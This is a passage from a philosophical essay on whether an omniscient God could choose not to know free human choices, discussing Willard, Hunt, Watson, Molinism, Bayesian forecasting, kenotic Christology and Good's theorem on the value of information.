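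Willard's God and Swinburne's God both choose whether to let Jones be free, not whether to know what he will freely do. For God to be able to know a free decision and decline to, the foreknowledge argument would have to be wrong. Jones would then be free even if God looked, so God would need some other reason not to look, such as wanting his promises to Jones to be sincere.

The story of Peter raises the same problem. On the night of his arrest, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him three times, and Peter does. Hunt lists open theists' explanations, which are that Jesus might have been warning Peter what would happen if he didn't change, estimating probabilities, or relying on God's intention to make it happen. Willard could give the simpler explanation that God looked at that particular night, but then, on Willard's own reasoning, Peter did not deny Jesus freely. If Peter could act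 freely even though God had looked, then Jones can too.

Todd made a related complaint about Hasker and Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher with a similar view. Both accept that if God knew everything, nobody would act freely, and infer that God does not know everything. Todd (2014), in *Against Limited Foreknowledge*, contends that this implies only that the fatalist's argument goes wrong, not where, although people have commonly taken it to explain the error. Their response is a bit like answering a proof that nothing moves by getting up and walking across the room. Todd then develops what he considers the most promising explanation they could offer, and argues that it makes the truths God is supposed not to know look even more clearly "ungrounded", meaning that nothing in reality makes them true.

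Willard can explain that God lacks the problematic belief because God didn't look. This seems at first to give Willard an advantage, but it doesn't explain how looking could take away one of Jones's options. If what God sees depends on what Jones will choose, the choice still seems to be Jones's. If it doesn't, God is picking the answer rather than looking at it.

The grounding worry is also worse for Willard. Hasker's God doesn't know the answer in any event, so Hasker can leave it mysterious what makes the answer true. If Willard's God could find out by looking, there must be something to see. Rhoda thinks that God is directly acquainted with all of reality. On that view, if tomorrow's events already exist, God is acquainted with them and has not declined to look. If they don't exist yet, and nothing that does exist settles them, it isn't clear what he would be looking at. Willard could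 deny that God is acquainted with everything there is, but that would depart further from what most theists believe.

### Looking a little at a time

If God chose not to know one fact about the future, he would have to give up much other knowledge too. Suppose that Jones will accept the post and that his daughter will be born while he is working there. If God knows this about her birth, he knows that Jones will accept. Most of what happens in Jones's life from tomorrow on could reveal his choice, as could much of what happens to anyone who meets him. God would also have to lack middle knowledge about Jones. If he knew what Jones would do in exactly these circumstances, and knew that Jones would be in them, he could infer what Jones will do.

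So God can't easily skip tomorrow and look at next year. It would be more natural for him to look ahead to some point and stop there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar proposal in which God looks at a little of the future, decides how to respond, and then looks a little further to see how people react.

The proposal addresses whether God could use his foreknowledge, rather than whether Jones is free. A God who saw the whole future at once would also see everything he himself was going to do, so the foreknowledge would come too late to be useful. If he saw Jones fall ill abroad, for example, he could not use this to keep Jones at home, because then Jones would not have fallen ill abroad and God would not have foreseen it.

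Looking at the future in stages lets God make decisions along the way. If he looks only as far as Jones's acceptance, he hasn't yet seen Jones arrive, so he can still decide to have a friend meet Jones at the airport before looking at the arrival. But he can't respond to the acceptance by changing anything that comes before it, because he has already seen that part.

The ability to know the future also doesn't help God foretell anything if he declines to look. In the encyclopedia's example, God has looked only as far as the end of 1935 and wants to warn people on the first day of 1936 that the Holocaust is coming. If people could still have prevented it in 1935, he doesn't know that it will happen. He can tell them it probably will, based on how things are going, but the God of open theism can do that too.

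Looking only part of the way into the future does not by itself protect Jones's freedom. Once God has looked as far as tomorrow, he infallibly believes today that Jones will accept tomorrow, and the foreknowledge argument applies as before. Jones escapes the argument only if God always stops short of the next free choice, and then God knows no more about free choices than Hasker's God does.

God gains only time to prepare by looking at the future beyond Jones's answer, since he can decide about the friend at the airport today instead of tomorrow. This advantage is small because, as Rhoda points out, a God who knows every possibility can decide in advance how he would respond to each. God can resolve today to send the friend if Jones accepts, without knowing whether he will.

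## Whether one must know a thing in order to refuse to know it

To leave Jones's answer unknown on purpose, God has to pass over it without first finding out what it is. Watson doubted that this makes sense. He was replying to the Chevalier Ramsay, who held that it is "a matter of choice in God, to think of finite ideas", so that God could leave some events out of his thoughts and still have infinite knowledge. Watson's objection takes up a single sentence, and its steps are roughly these:

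1. If God chooses to know some events and not others, he has a reason for refusing the ones he refuses.
2. That reason can come only from the nature and circumstances of those events.
3. God can't have such a reason without knowing something about the events.
4. So God already partly knows the events he refuses to know.

Watson concluded that Ramsay's doctrine is "somewhat contradictory". John Miley, a later Methodist theologian, was less cautious, saying that voluntary nescience "must imply a knowledge of the things which he chooses not to know" (quoted in Porter 2004, *Things That May Be Only?*).

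Miley's version doesn't follow from Watson's, because one can know a good deal about a fact without knowing the fact. Suppose a woman's father had Huntington's disease, so she had an even chance of inheriting it. She could take a test to find out, but she decides not to. She knows what the disease does, what the two possible results are and how likely each is, and her reasons for avoiding the test depend on all of this but not on the result. In the same way, God could know that Jones will say yes or no tomorrow, think it important that the choice be Jones's, and choose not to know which he will say.

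The objection does work when the reason for refusing depends on how things turn out. The woman can't choose to take the test only if the news is good. If God wanted to avoid knowing about sins and nothing else, he would have to know which choices will be sins before he could leave them out.

Biblical prophecy makes this problem harder. A defender of voluntary nescience who accepts the prophecies must hold that God looked at Peter's future choice but not at Jones's. If God looked because Peter was going to deny Jesus, he knew about the denial before he looked. The defender could say instead that God looked at that night because of his own plans for it, and learned of the denials by looking.

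God might also choose what not to know for no reason, as Swinburne's God might choose Israel over Moab. That avoids step 1, but random ignorance would protect Jones only by luck.

### Refusing by kind, by default or by rule

God could refuse to know a whole kind of thing, such as every free human choice, without knowing any particular one. An employer who refuses to know job applicants' ages needs to know only what an age is.

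Identifying which future events belong to the kind is harder. Jones's answer tomorrow will be a free choice only if the employer doesn't withdraw the offer tonight, and that depends on the employer's free choice, which God is also refusing to know. Adam Clarke had part of a solution. In the wording Porter quotes, God is not obliged to know as certain "what He Himself has made contingent". God knows that he gave Jones free will, so he can refuse to know Jones's choices without first examining Jones's future. He can decide to know nothing about what any free being will do, or about anything that depends on it.

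This answers Watson, since God's reason for refusing now comes from what he has done and not from the events. But it leaves God with no foreknowledge of human affairs except of what he means to bring about himself. Each exception for a prophet would need its own reason.

Another possibility is that God never considers the question. Hunt (1995), in *Dispositional Omniscience*, gives the example of John, who might remember that 7 plus 4 is 11, be able to work it out, or, if a brain injury had left him unable to add, carry a calculator. Hunt proposes counting all three as grades of knowledge, though he admits that the calculator case stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. He then suggests that God's knowledge of the future might be of the calculator kind. God would know whether Jones will accept as soon as he considered the matter, but he refrains from considering it.

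Hunt thinks Jones would be free if God had not considered whether Jones will accept. In that case, God had no belief yesterday about Jones's answer and no stored record of it, so the foreknowledge argument has no fixed fact about God's mind to start from. Yesterday it was true only that God would have believed that Jones will accept if God had considered the question, and Hunt takes that to depend on what Jones does tomorrow.

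Watson's demand for a reason seems out of place here. Most people have never wondered how many spoons their neighbors own, and they didn't need a reason not to, but nobody would call this a refusal to know. If the question about Jones has never come up for God, he hasn't chosen to leave it unanswered. If it has come up, Hunt's God knows the answer, because once he considers a question, nothing could keep him from knowing the truth about it. The woman can think about her test for months without learning the result, but Hunt's God has no such interval in which to decide not to find out.

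Hunt could reply that thinking *of* a question is different from asking it. One can think of the millionth digit of pi without trying to find out what it is. He needs some such distinction anyway, because he wants God to be able to plan by deciding "If this happens, I will do that" without knowing whether it will happen. To promise Jones work at home if he refuses, God has to think of Jones refusing without considering whether he will. People do this all the time, but it is less clear that a mind could if every answer were instantly available to it.

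God could perhaps have someone else keep the knowledge from him. In a blinded drug trial, a pharmacist knows which patients are getting the drug and the doctors don't. The doctors need to know only that there is a list. Similarly, God might appoint an angel to see what Jones will do and not tell God.

This wouldn't help Jones. If the angel infallibly believed yesterday that Jones will accept, the foreknowledge argument works just as well with the angel in place of God. God would also have to avoid knowing what the angel believes, which is as hard as avoiding knowledge of Jones's answer.

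The angel could also give the answer away by saying nothing. Suppose that the angel holds back bad news nine times in ten and good news one time in ten, and that a refusal would be bad news. God starts at even odds and hears nothing. Silence is nine times as likely if Jones is going to refuse, so God should now be 90% sure that Jones will refuse. The silence is uninformative only if the angel is equally likely to withhold either answer. Likewise, an agent's own choice not to look is uninformative only if the reason for it applies equally to either answer. Willard's God meets this condition, because he wants Jones to be free whichever answer Jones is going to give.

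### Keeping the premises and leaving out the conclusion

The woman who declined the test may still find out whether she carries the gene. If her son turns out to carry it, and there is no trace of it on his father's side, then she carries it too. Once she knows these facts, she can remain ignorant of her own status only by failing to draw the conclusion. An agent that sees every consequence of what it knows can never be ignorant in that way.

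Middle knowledge is the clearest case. Molina and his followers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, divide God's knowledge into three parts. God's *natural* knowledge is of every way the world could go. His *middle* knowledge is of what each possible person would do in each possible situation. His *free* knowledge is of how the world will actually go, and he has it because he has decided what to create. Now go back to last month, before Jones had the offer:

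1. God knows that if the employer offered Jones the post in certain circumstances, Jones would accept. (Middle knowledge)
2. God knows that he will let those circumstances come about, and that the employer will then make the offer. (God's decision, with middle knowledge about the employer)
3. So God knows that Jones will accept. (From 1 and 2)

God can avoid the conclusion only if one of the premises is false. If premise 2 is false, he doesn't know his own plans, or doesn't know what they will lead to. This also avoids the conclusion for only a month, because once the offer is on Jones's desk, God would have to be ignorant of the present.

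God could not choose to give up middle knowledge. It is "middle" because he has it before he wills anything, in the order of explanation if not in time, so he never had an opportunity to decline it. If God lacks middle knowledge, that is because there is none to have or because nobody could have it.

In a footnote, Watson says that the real question about middle knowledge was whether God could foreknow both the circumstances in which a free agent would be placed and what the agent would do in them. Some followers of the Dutch theologian Arminius had borrowed middle knowledge from the Jesuits. They cited Jesus's remark that Tyre and Sidon would have repented if they had seen the miracles he did elsewhere. God could know this without knowing anything about the future, because the two cities never saw the miracles, whereas Jones does get his offer.

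Perhaps God could hold both premises without drawing the conclusion. On Aquinas's view this is impossible, because God sees everything at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the twentieth-century philosopher George Mavrodes conjectured that God infers everything he knows. Such a God might not draw every inference. Hunt thinks ordinary usage doesn't settle whether someone who could infer a thing already believes it.

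The foreknowledge argument against Jones's freedom works whether or not God ever concluded that Jones will accept. If God infallibly believed both premises yesterday, nobody can now do anything about his having believed them, and together they entail that Jones will accept. Hunt makes a related point about stored beliefs. He imagines that Jones comes home and fails to notice a note that the lawn needs mowing. The note's content was settled whether or not he read it. Hunt's calculator model therefore helps only if God would find out about Jones by looking afresh at the future. If God would work it out from things he already believes, those beliefs are enough to cause the problem.

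In a determined world, the laws of nature and a complete description of the world at any time, even the day Jones was born, together entail what he will say tomorrow. So God can't stay ignorant of Jones's answer by giving up some knowledge of the present alone. God would have to lack some knowledge of every moment in history. The gap might be small if Jones is wavering and some tiny event will decide his answer. If Jones has wanted to live abroad since he was ten, God would have to be ignorant of something as large as Jones's character.

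Knowing other events can also reveal the answer. Watson mentions the prophecy that Cyrus of Persia would take Babylon during a midnight feast, when the gates were open and unguarded. He argues that God couldn't have known this without knowing that Cyrus would choose to attack and that the king of Babylon would choose to feast. That seems right. Watson says the same about the Roman destruction of Jerusalem, where he thinks God must have foreseen the choices of the senate, the generals and the soldiers on both sides. This claims too much, because God had to know that enough Romans would fight, but any one soldier could still have deserted. The outcome makes it more likely, but not certain, that a given soldier fought.

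On Hodge's view, God's own plans also settle what will happen. Teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame describe a similar reading of Aquinas, on which God causes every contingent event and so knows the future by knowing what he will cause. On these views, God can't be ignorant of Jones's answer unless he is ignorant of his own decision.

The theologian Matthew Levering argues from God's knowledge of himself. In a passage that appears in First Things' *God's self-ignorance*, he says that a cause couldn't know itself completely without knowing all the effects that could come from it. God would then know that he could create a Jones who accepts and a Jones who refuses. But to know which will happen, he would still need to know what he has decided and how far he has left the decision to Jones.

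### Sixty-four to one

Suppose instead that Jones has libertarian freedom, nobody has middle knowledge, and God has decreed nothing about Jones's answer. Then nothing God knows entails that Jones will accept, but much of what God knows may still make it likely.

Joel Hayes, a nineteenth-century writer on foreknowledge whom Porter discusses, thought that God could be practically certain how people will act as a class without being certain about any individual. We can then suppose that God knows that half of the people who get offers like this one accept them, and that he starts at even odds.

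God also knows that this month Jones has enrolled in a language course, asked an agent to value his house, and stopped applying for jobs at home. Each of these is four times as likely if Jones is going to accept as if he is going to refuse. For instance, 40% of those who go on to accept such offers have enrolled in a course by this stage, compared with 10% of those who go on to refuse. Suppose also that the three facts are independent given Jones's answer, so that once we know the answer, learning one of them doesn't change the probability of the others.

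By Bayes' theorem, the odds that Jones will accept after God learns a fact are the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the fact is if Jones will accept than if he won't. Learning about the language course raises God's odds from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. The house valuation raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. With all three facts, the odds are 64 to 1, or a little over 98%.

To get back to 50%, God has to give up every one of these facts. If he ignores only the course, he is still 94% confident that Jones will accept. He must also give up whatever would reveal the facts, such as the language teacher's class list and the appointments in the agent's diary. Giving up only the striking facts would not be enough, because ten independent facts, each just one and a half times as likely if Jones will accept, would by themselves raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1, and God knows far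 more than ten facts about Jones. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system inferring from partial data.

In real life the facts would not be independent. If Jones enrolled in the course and had the house valued out of the same enthusiasm, the valuation adds little once God knows about the course. Libertarian freedom also limits how confident God can be. If there is a real chance of one in ten that Jones will refuse, given everything true today, then God can know everything true today and still be only 90% sure that Jones won't refuse.

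Better evidence about an unsettled choice brings one closer to the true chance, which may be 60%. Older writers tended to overlook this limit. Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher whom Watson quotes, pointed out that we can often tell what another person will do, that a wiser man who knew the person well could do better, and that an angel could do better still. He thought it reasonable to suppose that God's knowledge of free choices is more certain than that of men and angels by as much as God is more perfect than they are. Isaac Watts, the hymn writer, held that God can foresee events in free causes, much as we foresee them in necessary ones, because he has a full view of "all concomitant circumstances". McCabe, the Methodist who defended divine nescience, was more careful. He thought that God's estimate could come "to resemble prescience itself" in many cases, but he agreed with another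 writer that the will can always prove a prediction wrong.

A forecast of 98% threatens Jones's freedom no more than Smith's prediction did, unless God can "bootstrap" from it to certainty, as Fischer proposed and Karczewska and Karczewska explain. If God can, the language course and the house valuation might be enough to revive the foreknowledge argument.

Even without that step, the forecast weakens any other reason God might have for staying ignorant. Sanders's worry about the promise of work at home, for instance, is only slightly smaller if God is 98% sure, rather than certain, that he'll never have to keep it.

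### When ignorance is stable

The condition for staying ignorant applies to everything the agent still knows, including its plans, its reason for looking away and the fact that it has looked away. An agent that sees every consequence of what it knows can avoid being certain of Jones's answer only if all of this knowledge, taken together, is consistent with both answers. Its estimate stays at the starting odds only if that knowledge is equally likely whether Jones will accept or refuse.

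"Taken together" matters because facts that are harmless individually may not be harmless in combination. If Jones will accept only if his two sisters give him the same advice, knowing what one of them will say may tell God nothing about his choice, but knowing what both will say could rule out his accepting. Facts can also cancel, as when one favors acceptance by 4 to 1 and another favors refusal by the same amount. But an agent that set out to keep only facts that cancel would have to know what the discarded ones showed, and Watson's objection would then apply.

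Molina's God can't avoid being certain about the future. Neither can a God who decrees everything, or one who knows everything about the present and the laws of a deterministic world. The same is true of Adam Clarke's God if past, present and future are one "Now" to him.

Swinburne's God can choose not to know what Jones will do without first knowing it, because nothing he knows settles it. Willard's God can too, but only if the present leaves Jones's choice open and God has no middle knowledge, has decreed nothing about what Jones will do, and also chooses not to know any later event that would reveal it. He then knows just what Swinburne's God knows about Jones, but Willard says he could look ahead and find out.

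None of these versions meets the stricter condition, since each lets God know everything about the present. According to the encyclopedia's entry on omniscience, the British philosopher Peter Geach held that there is no future to be known apart from "present trends and tendencies". The language course and the house valuation are present trends, so Geach's God would also put the probability that Jones accepts at 98%. To stay at 50%, God would have to avoid knowing what Jones did this month. He would then not be omniscient even in Swinburne's attenuated sense, which requires him to know every truth about the present and the past.

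## Whether an agent that already knows can come not to know

Suppose God could avoid knowing Jones's answer and everything that would reveal it. He would still have to start avoiding that knowledge at some point. Classical theism, as Hunt (2009) describes it in *The Providential Advantage of Divine Foreknowledge*, holds that God has always known everything that would happen. On this view, God already knew last week that Jones will accept, so it was too late to decline to find out. He also knew whether he was about to choose ignorance.

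If God was not yet all-knowing last week, he could decline to know the future, but this would not be a case of an all-knowing being choosing ignorance. If he is outside time, he has no before and after, so he can't first know and then stop knowing.

### Choosing what one already knows one will choose

Some philosophers think nobody can decide to do what they already know they will do. Richard Taylor argued in 1964 that deliberation requires ignorance. He imagined a governor who says, "I am, as a result of my forthcoming deliberations, going to reprieve Smith." If the governor knows this, he seems to have nothing left to deliberate about.

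In *Divine Providence and Simple Foreknowledge* (1993), Hunt applies this to God. Each fact God learns about the future makes his decisions better informed but leaves him one fewer thing to decide. Once he knows everything, he can decide nothing, so he would do best to know only part of the future. But if Taylor is right, a God who already knows everything can't decide to give up the excess knowledge, because he already knows about that decision too.

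Bruce Reichenbach, in *Omniscience and deliberation* (1984), grants for the sake of argument that God can't deliberate, but denies that this stops God from acting intentionally. David Basinger objected that most theists think God weighs alternatives when he answers prayers or decides what to create. Pendergraft, in *Against deliberation restrictions*, replies that people weigh alternatives because they don't know which is best, and that God does know.

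Tomis Kapitan argued that an all-knowing God couldn't act intentionally either. Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. To be an agent, one must at some time acquire an intention to do something.
2. One can acquire an intention to do something only if one regards doing it as an open alternative.
3. One can regard it as open only if one doesn't know whether one will do it.
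4. So every agent is ignorant of something.

*The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action* (Kapitan 1994) bases its argument on a principle of "least effort", according to which nobody intends to do something without first feeling that the effort is needed, that it might succeed, and that it is not yet settled whether they will make the effort.

Hunt rejects steps 1 and 3. Against step 1, he says in *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action* (1996) that Kapitan confuses being resolved with becoming resolved. Someone who decided two hours ago to phone his mother this evening still intends to phone her, although he is no longer making up his mind. People usually acquire their intentions, but God might always have had his. Taking an umbrella is intentional because one does it out of a belief that it is raining and a desire not to get wet. The intention could depend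 on that belief and desire without having come after them.

Pendergraft argues against step 3 with a case he owes to Hunt. A company invites many plaintiffs, one by one, to accept a secret settlement, and Gavin is the last. Everyone before him has accepted, and he has no reason to think he is different, so he knows that he will accept too. When he sees the terms, he can still weigh them. Pendergraft says that Gavin has settled what he *will* do but not what *to* do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes the question of whether you will lose from the question of whether to lose, which you can ask only about yourself.

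I find Gavin's case convincing for Gavin, but he could be wrong about himself, and he hasn't yet seen the terms. Pendergraft doubts that certainty would make a difference, because he thinks a lack of control is what prevents deliberation. He agrees that on the traditional view no facts are ever unavailable to God, but says that such a God doesn't need to deliberate. If so, God could always have intended to make himself ignorant and always have known that he would. This isn't paradoxical, since a patient can choose a sedative knowing that it will erase her memory of the morning.

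A worse problem comes from the foreknowledge argument. If God infallibly believed last week that he would make himself ignorant, then by that argument nobody can now prevent it, and he doesn't do it freely. In his reply to Hunt, Kapitan suggests a similar argument about God's actions in general, and Hunt answers that it succeeds if and only if the foreknowledge argument does.

Anyone who wants God to choose ignorance so that Jones can be free must accept the argument that foreknowledge rules out freedom. But then, if God knew everything beforehand, his choice of ignorance wasn't free either. One could say that God's freedom doesn't require alternatives, but would then need to explain why Jones's does. Or one could say that God didn't know what he would choose, which is Swinburne's view of many of God's choices, but then God wasn't omniscient in the standard sense when he chose.

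### First in explanation, not in time

There is a way to avoid the problem of timing. God's choice might explain his ignorance without having come before it.

Hasker (2024), in *Et Tu, Zimmerman?*, notes that believers in complete foreknowledge also need an order of dependence that isn't an order in time. On their view, God has already made every decision he will ever make, yet his decision to expel Adam from Eden presupposes both his decision to let Adam be tempted and Adam's giving in. Hunt points out that gold is malleable because of its atomic structure, though the gold never existed without being malleable. In the same way, God's ignorance of Jones's answer might come from his choice without his ever having known the answer. This would work whether God is timeless or has always existed in time.

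But God can't have chosen ignorance because of what Jones will say. Hunt discusses the principle that a decision can't depend on a belief if that belief depends on a future event that depends on the decision. Choosing ignorance because of Jones's answer would be at least as bad, since the choice would remove the belief it was based on. A person can read a letter, dislike its contents and then try to forget it, because the reading comes first. If nothing comes first for God, the choice has to be based on something other than Jones's answer, such as a general wish to leave free choices alone.

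This God has never known what Jones will say, so he has not gone from knowing to not knowing. Someone who thinks God is omniscient by nature will say he could not have made this choice at any point in the order of explanation.

If God is in time, he also has to keep to his choice. Swinburne argues that nobody can completely settle an event before it is over, because an agent can change his mind in the meantime. If that is right, a God who has always refused to know about Jones, but is able to find out, could still do so tonight.

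### Forgetting

If God already knows what Jones will say, he can stop knowing it only by losing the belief. Losing it would come too late to protect Jones's freedom, but it might help God make a decision or a sincere promise.

Hunt adapts Taylor's story of Osmo, a man who finds a book that correctly describes his future. The book says that on 8 May he will find a winning lottery ticket at 7th and Elm, which is not on his usual way to work. If Osmo forgets this before he decides which way to walk, he can decide as anyone else would, but then the book hasn't helped him decide.

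To forget Jones's answer, God would have to forget everything that entails or reveals it, including that he once believed it. Jones's friend Smith can remember predicting that Jones would accept and still wonder whether the prediction was right. God can't be wrong, so if he remembers believing last week that Jones would accept, he knows that Jones will accept. He would also have to forget his reason for anything he did because of that belief. If he arranged last week for a friend to meet Jones at a foreign airport, he can't remember both the arrangement and the reason for it without learning the answer again.

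A God who has forgotten Jones's choice is ignorant of part of his own past, and so isn't omniscient even in Swinburne's attenuated sense. If he had never looked at the choice, he could still know everything about the past.

After forgetting how Jones would answer, he could still know that he once knew, just as someone can know that she has forgotten a telephone number. He could learn nothing about the answer from this, provided that he would have chosen to forget either answer. Knowing more than that would undo the forgetting.

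How easily God could recover the belief also matters. Hunt counted being able to find something out as a grade of knowledge, and in *God's Extended Mind* he argues that knowledge doesn't require an internal representation. If Hunt is right, a God who could recover Jones's answer at will would still know it. To forget it, God would have to make himself unable to recover it, at least for a while.

In Jeremiah, God says of his people, "I will remember their sin no more." This seems to describe God forgetting, but it is more natural to take "remember" to mean acting on what one knows. When Genesis says that God "remembered Noah" during the flood, it doesn't mean that God had forgotten him. Likewise, not remembering sins means not holding them against people, which God can do while knowing exactly what they did. Paul describes in his letter to the Galatians how he persecuted the church, so if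 God literally forgot sins, God would have to be unaware of what that letter says.

### The Son who does not know the day

Christ is the best-developed case of a divine person who is said to lack knowledge by choice. In Mark 13:32, Jesus says that only the Father knows the day or hour of the end, not the angels or the Son. Christians who believe that Jesus is God have to explain how he could fail to know this.

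Augustine took the verse to mean that the Son knew and wasn't going to tell his disciples. But the Father hadn't told them either, so on this reading it's hard to see why Jesus says the Father knows.

Kenotic theologians, who appeal to Paul's letter to the Philippians, accept that Jesus didn't know. They disagree about what happened to his knowledge.

Gottfried Thomasius, a nineteenth-century German Lutheran, distinguished the attributes God has in himself, such as holiness and love, from those he has only in relation to the world, including omniscience. He held that the Son gave up the second kind when he became human. Omniscience doesn't fit the second kind very well, because God would have known every truth, including truths about himself, even if he had never created anything.

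Charles Gore, an Anglican bishop, held that the Son gave up the use of his omniscience within his human life, and thought he might have gone on sustaining the universe outside it. That possibility helps to answer William Temple, later Archbishop of Canterbury, who asked what was happening to the rest of the universe while Christ was on earth. But if the Son still knew everything outside his human life, he had not simply stopped knowing.

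P. T. Forsyth, a Scottish Congregationalist, thought that the Son's omniscience changed from actual to potential. This resembles Adam Clarke's view that omniscience is a power to know, but Forsyth doesn't need Clarke's definition. He can say that the Son once knew everything, then kept only the potential to know it, and during that time was not omniscient.

If any of these accounts is true, an all-knowing person can come not to know. However, the Son's ignorance is much easier to reverse than a solitary God's would be, because the Father, if he is a distinct person, still knows the day and can give the knowledge back. A solitary God who had forgotten Jones's answer could perhaps recover it by looking at Jones again. If he had forgotten something that only he ever knew, such as why he once chose Israel over Moab, it isn't clear how he could recover it.

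The Father's knowledge also means that the Son's ignorance can't protect anyone's freedom from the foreknowledge argument. Kenotic theologians don't usually claim that it does. They want to explain how the Son could share a human life, and the Father's knowledge doesn't matter for that purpose.

### Omniscient unless he chooses otherwise

The American philosopher Stephen Davis defends a kenotic account against the objection that God is omniscient by nature. He proposes that God is by nature omniscient *unless he freely and temporarily chooses otherwise*. The Son could then give up his knowledge for some years without ceasing to be God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis accepted a version of the standard definition of omniscience in 1983. On that definition the Son was not omniscient while he was ignorant of the day, which Davis's proposal allows.

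Davis's qualification is consistent, but the same qualification could protect any attribute. If someone said that God is essentially good unless he freely and temporarily chooses otherwise, most theists would reply that a God who could stop being good for a while isn't essentially good. Davis needs a reason for treating knowledge differently. He could say that a perfect being might give up knowledge but not goodness, because only giving up knowledge can be an act of love. That seems right to me, but it means that love explains what God's nature allows, and that knowing everything is less central to being God than many theists have thought.

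The word "temporarily" also needs support. If the Son forgot that he had chosen to be ignorant for a limited time, his choice would not by itself end his ignorance. He would need to remember the plan or rely on the Father.

### Two minds

Other philosophers deny that the Son lost any knowledge. Thomas Morris, in *The Logic of God Incarnate* (1986), proposes that Christ had two minds. His divine mind knew everything, including everything in his human mind, while his human mind knew only what it had learned in the ordinary way and what the divine mind let through. On this view, Jesus was speaking from his human mind when he said that the Son didn't know the day.

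Swinburne's version, in *The Christian God* (1994), draws on Freud. A mother refuses to admit to herself that her son is dead. When asked, she honestly denies it, but she also throws away some of his belongings, which suggests that she believes he is dead. Swinburne thinks God could similarly keep two systems of belief and let only the human one guide what he does as a human being.

This removes the problem of timing, because the Son knew the day all along. Whether he also didn't know it depends on what we are asking. We would probably say that the mother knows, in a way, that her son is dead, but we wouldn't accuse her of lying. Christ's case is harder because his divine mind sets up the division on purpose, and the mother doesn't. If I give a friend my diary and ask him to keep it from me, I can honestly say that I don't know when the party is, but if I can open the diary whenever I like,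 saying so is at best a half-truth.

Zimmerman, an open theist, considers an arrangement like this for foreknowledge in general. Hasker reports that he supposes God's knowledge of the future is "screened off" from his deliberation, though God may still be aware of it. God can consult parts of it when they are useful. In Zimmerman's example, Adam and Eve face separate temptations at the same moment, and God looks up how Adam responds before deciding a detail of Eve's temptation. He could instead have looked up Eve's response before deciding a detail of Adam's, but he can't make each decision depend on both responses.

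Hasker doubts that anyone could keep the parts separate. Suppose God foresaw in 1940 that German troops would trap the Allies at Dunkirk, and arranged calm seas and fog to help them escape. The weather beforehand would have affected the troops' movements, so full knowledge of the encirclement would already have reflected God's decision about the weather. Hunt suggests that God could have spoiled the German airmen's sausage instead. Hasker answers that rotting sausage gives off gas and heat, some of which might reach the events God foresaw.

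Hunt also replies, more simply, that God needs to use only the bare fact that the Allies will be trapped. I think this is right, but somebody has to separate that fact from everything else. If God does this, then part of his mind knows everything that will happen and decides what the rest of his mind may know.

If an all-knowing agent keeps its knowledge from the part of itself that acts, Jones is no freer than he would be if an angel held that knowledge instead, but the agent may still be able to act fairly. A bank's traders can act fairly while its advisers hold secret information about a company, so long as none of it reaches the traders. The same might be true of an AI system whose parts don't share all their information.

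A promise is a harder case, because God makes it as one person. Suppose the part of God that doesn't know Jones's answer promises him work at home if he refuses. If the knowing part allowed the promise only because it would never have to be kept, God has misled Jones about how willing God was to help, even though the part that spoke was sincere. The promise is fully sincere only if God would have allowed it whichever answer Jones was going to give.

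## Whether the agent would have lasting reason not to look

Suppose an agent has managed not to know what Jones will do, but could find out at any time. It will stay ignorant only as long as it wants to. Decision theorists argue that no rational agent should want to stay ignorant, at least when it can get the information without giving anything up. The argument applies to God and any other powerful agent that cares what happens to people. Below, "the ruler" means any such agent.

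### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before making a decision, and expects to do better if the information might change that decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a neglected 1931 paper.

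Suppose a former colleague of Jones has a grudge against him, and there is a 20% chance that the colleague is planning to attack him this month. The attack would do 100 units of harm. The ruler can prevent it by warning Jones, but the warning would do 10 units of harm, because Jones would have to spend the month in hiding.

If the ruler doesn't look into the colleague's plans, it should warn Jones, because warning him means a loss of 10, while saying nothing means an average loss of 20 (20% of 100). If it does look, it needs to warn Jones only when there is a plan, so the average loss falls to 2 (20% of 10), which is 8 less than if it refuses to look.

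Even a fallible ruler can benefit from a forecast. Suppose its forecast is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a plan. When it forecasts an attack, the chance of one is 69%, and it should warn Jones. When it doesn't, the chance is under 3%, and it should say nothing. The average loss under this policy is 4.6, less than half the loss of 10 from always warning him, as the ruler would do without a forecast. A forecast that is right only 60% of the time wouldn't help, because the chance of an attack would be 27% after one forecast and 14% after the other, and either is high enough to justify a warning. But getting it wouldn't hurt, because the ruler would warn Jones anyway.

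The proof generalizes that last remark:

1. Let A be the best option for a ruler that doesn't look. (In the example, A is warning Jones.)
2. The expected value of A now is the average of what A would be worth after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is.
3. Whatever the ruler finds, it can still choose A. So its best option after any finding is worth at least as much as A is after that finding.
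4. So looking and then choosing is worth at least as much, on average, as choosing A now.

In symbols, where *e* stands for a possible finding, *a* for an option, P for probability and EU for expected utility:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e)

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality with a tax example in *Don't Look Now*. If a government that wants to maximize income gives each American state whichever tax regime yields the most income there, total income can't be lower than under a single national regime, because the government could have given any state the national one.

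### What the proof takes for granted

The usual informal statement of the theorem is too strong. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls it "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions. There are several, and an agent that wants to stay ignorant has to find one that fails in its case.

The information must be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that this rules out anything the agent itself counts as a cost, including time and lost opportunities.

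The agent must also know that it will respond sensibly to what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst option. Both should avoid information, but God would not have either problem.

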